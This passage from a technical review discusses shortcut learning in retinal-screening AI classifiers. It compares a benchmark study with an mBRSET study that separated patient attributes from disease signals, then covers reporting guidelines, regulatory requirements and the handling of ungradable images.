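The benchmark is still easy in one respect, because each collection had a single known confounder, labelled for every image. Developers would have to label lashes before they could apply the method to them. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network deprived of one shortcut may switch to another.

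### Separating out age, sex and insurance

*Disentanglement and Assessment of Shortcuts in Ophthalmological Retinal Imaging Exams* (Fernandes, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025), a study of real photographs, had much less success. It used mBRSET, a Brazilian collection of 5,164 photographs of 1,291 patients, taken with handheld cameras. The researchers trained three networks to detect retinopathy that needs referral, then tried to separate the signs of disease from one attribute of the patient. The study concerned age, sex and insurance, not artefacts, and used only high-quality photographs.

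| Network | Attribute separated out | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC for predicting the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Sex | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Swin V2 | Insurance | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Age | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The last column gives reason to doubt the first two results. DINOv2 could hardly predict sex, and Swin V2 could not predict insurance at all, so there was little for the method to remove. The changes of 2 and 3 points probably have another cause. The separated versions had a different structure, with a decoder that redraws the photograph, and were trained with different settings. A fair comparison would have used the same structure with the penalty switched off.

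The loss of 7 points for age is more informative, because ConvNeXt V2 could predict age well. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the network had relied on age to detect retinopathy. The method may also have removed signs of disease along with signs of ageing, since disease and ageing both affect the vessels. The gap in AUROC between younger and older patients did narrow, from 4 points to 1.

At the same time, the gap between insured and uninsured patients grew from 3 points to 21. This increase is uncertain because the test set had only 39 photographs of insured patients, and the AUROCs reported for them before separation are consistent with only four cases of referable disease. With so few cases, misjudging one could change the gap by many points.

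The two studies do not contradict each other. Müller and Berens created a strong correlation and then tested on images where it was reversed, which is where a remedy should help most. Fernandes and colleagues tested on photographs from the same collection, where a network that stops using a helpful correlation should lose accuracy. Their result shows that separating factors can reduce accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would help in a new clinic.

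### What a report on a classifier should disclose

Readers can judge the risk of a shortcut only if they know how the photographs were distributed. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports that papers on diagnostic AI often leave out where the data came from, how missing data were handled and the results for subgroups. STARD-AI, a 2025 reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, covers the origin and preparation of the data, external evaluation and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026). *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) says that STARD-AI's length may discourage its use.

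The most useful disclosure for a retinal classifier is a table that counts diseased and healthy eyes by camera, clinic and period in both the training and test sets. The table takes very little effort to compile, and readers could immediately see if one camera had supplied most of the cases. The report should then give sensitivity and specificity for each camera at the same referral threshold, with confidence intervals.

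The US rule for retinal software in the eCFR requires confidence intervals and does not let a maker treat two photographs of one patient as independent without a good reason. The eCFR rule for radiology software requires test data to include enough cases from groups defined by confounders and by how the image was taken, and a third eCFR rule requires makers to describe their training data by the same kinds of group. The retinal rule contains neither of these requirements.

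The AUROC within a single quality grade, or a single camera, does not change when an error raises every score in that group equally. A report should therefore give the rates of false alarms and missed cases for each grade, and ideally for photographs with and without lids, lashes and haze.

Ungradable images belong in the results too. *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* deliberately excluded low-quality examinations, but acknowledges that their effect must be known to establish accuracy in practice. Such images can be common. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, 72 of 587 participants had ungradable images of at least one eye, including 52 with ungradable images of both.

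*Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, sets a better example. Under a rule set in advance, it counted any image the software could not grade as a positive result, because Australian guidelines refer such patients anyway. Its main analysis still left out people with one ungradable eye if the other eye had no referable disease, but kept them if it did, which biases the sample towards disease. A second analysis included everyone.

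Counting ungradable images as positive makes sensitivity look better and specificity look worse, so studies should report both. If ungradable images were as common among healthy patients as they were overall at Karlsburg, a program with 90% specificity on gradable images would refer 429 of every 1,000 healthy patients, 366 of them because it could not grade their photographs.
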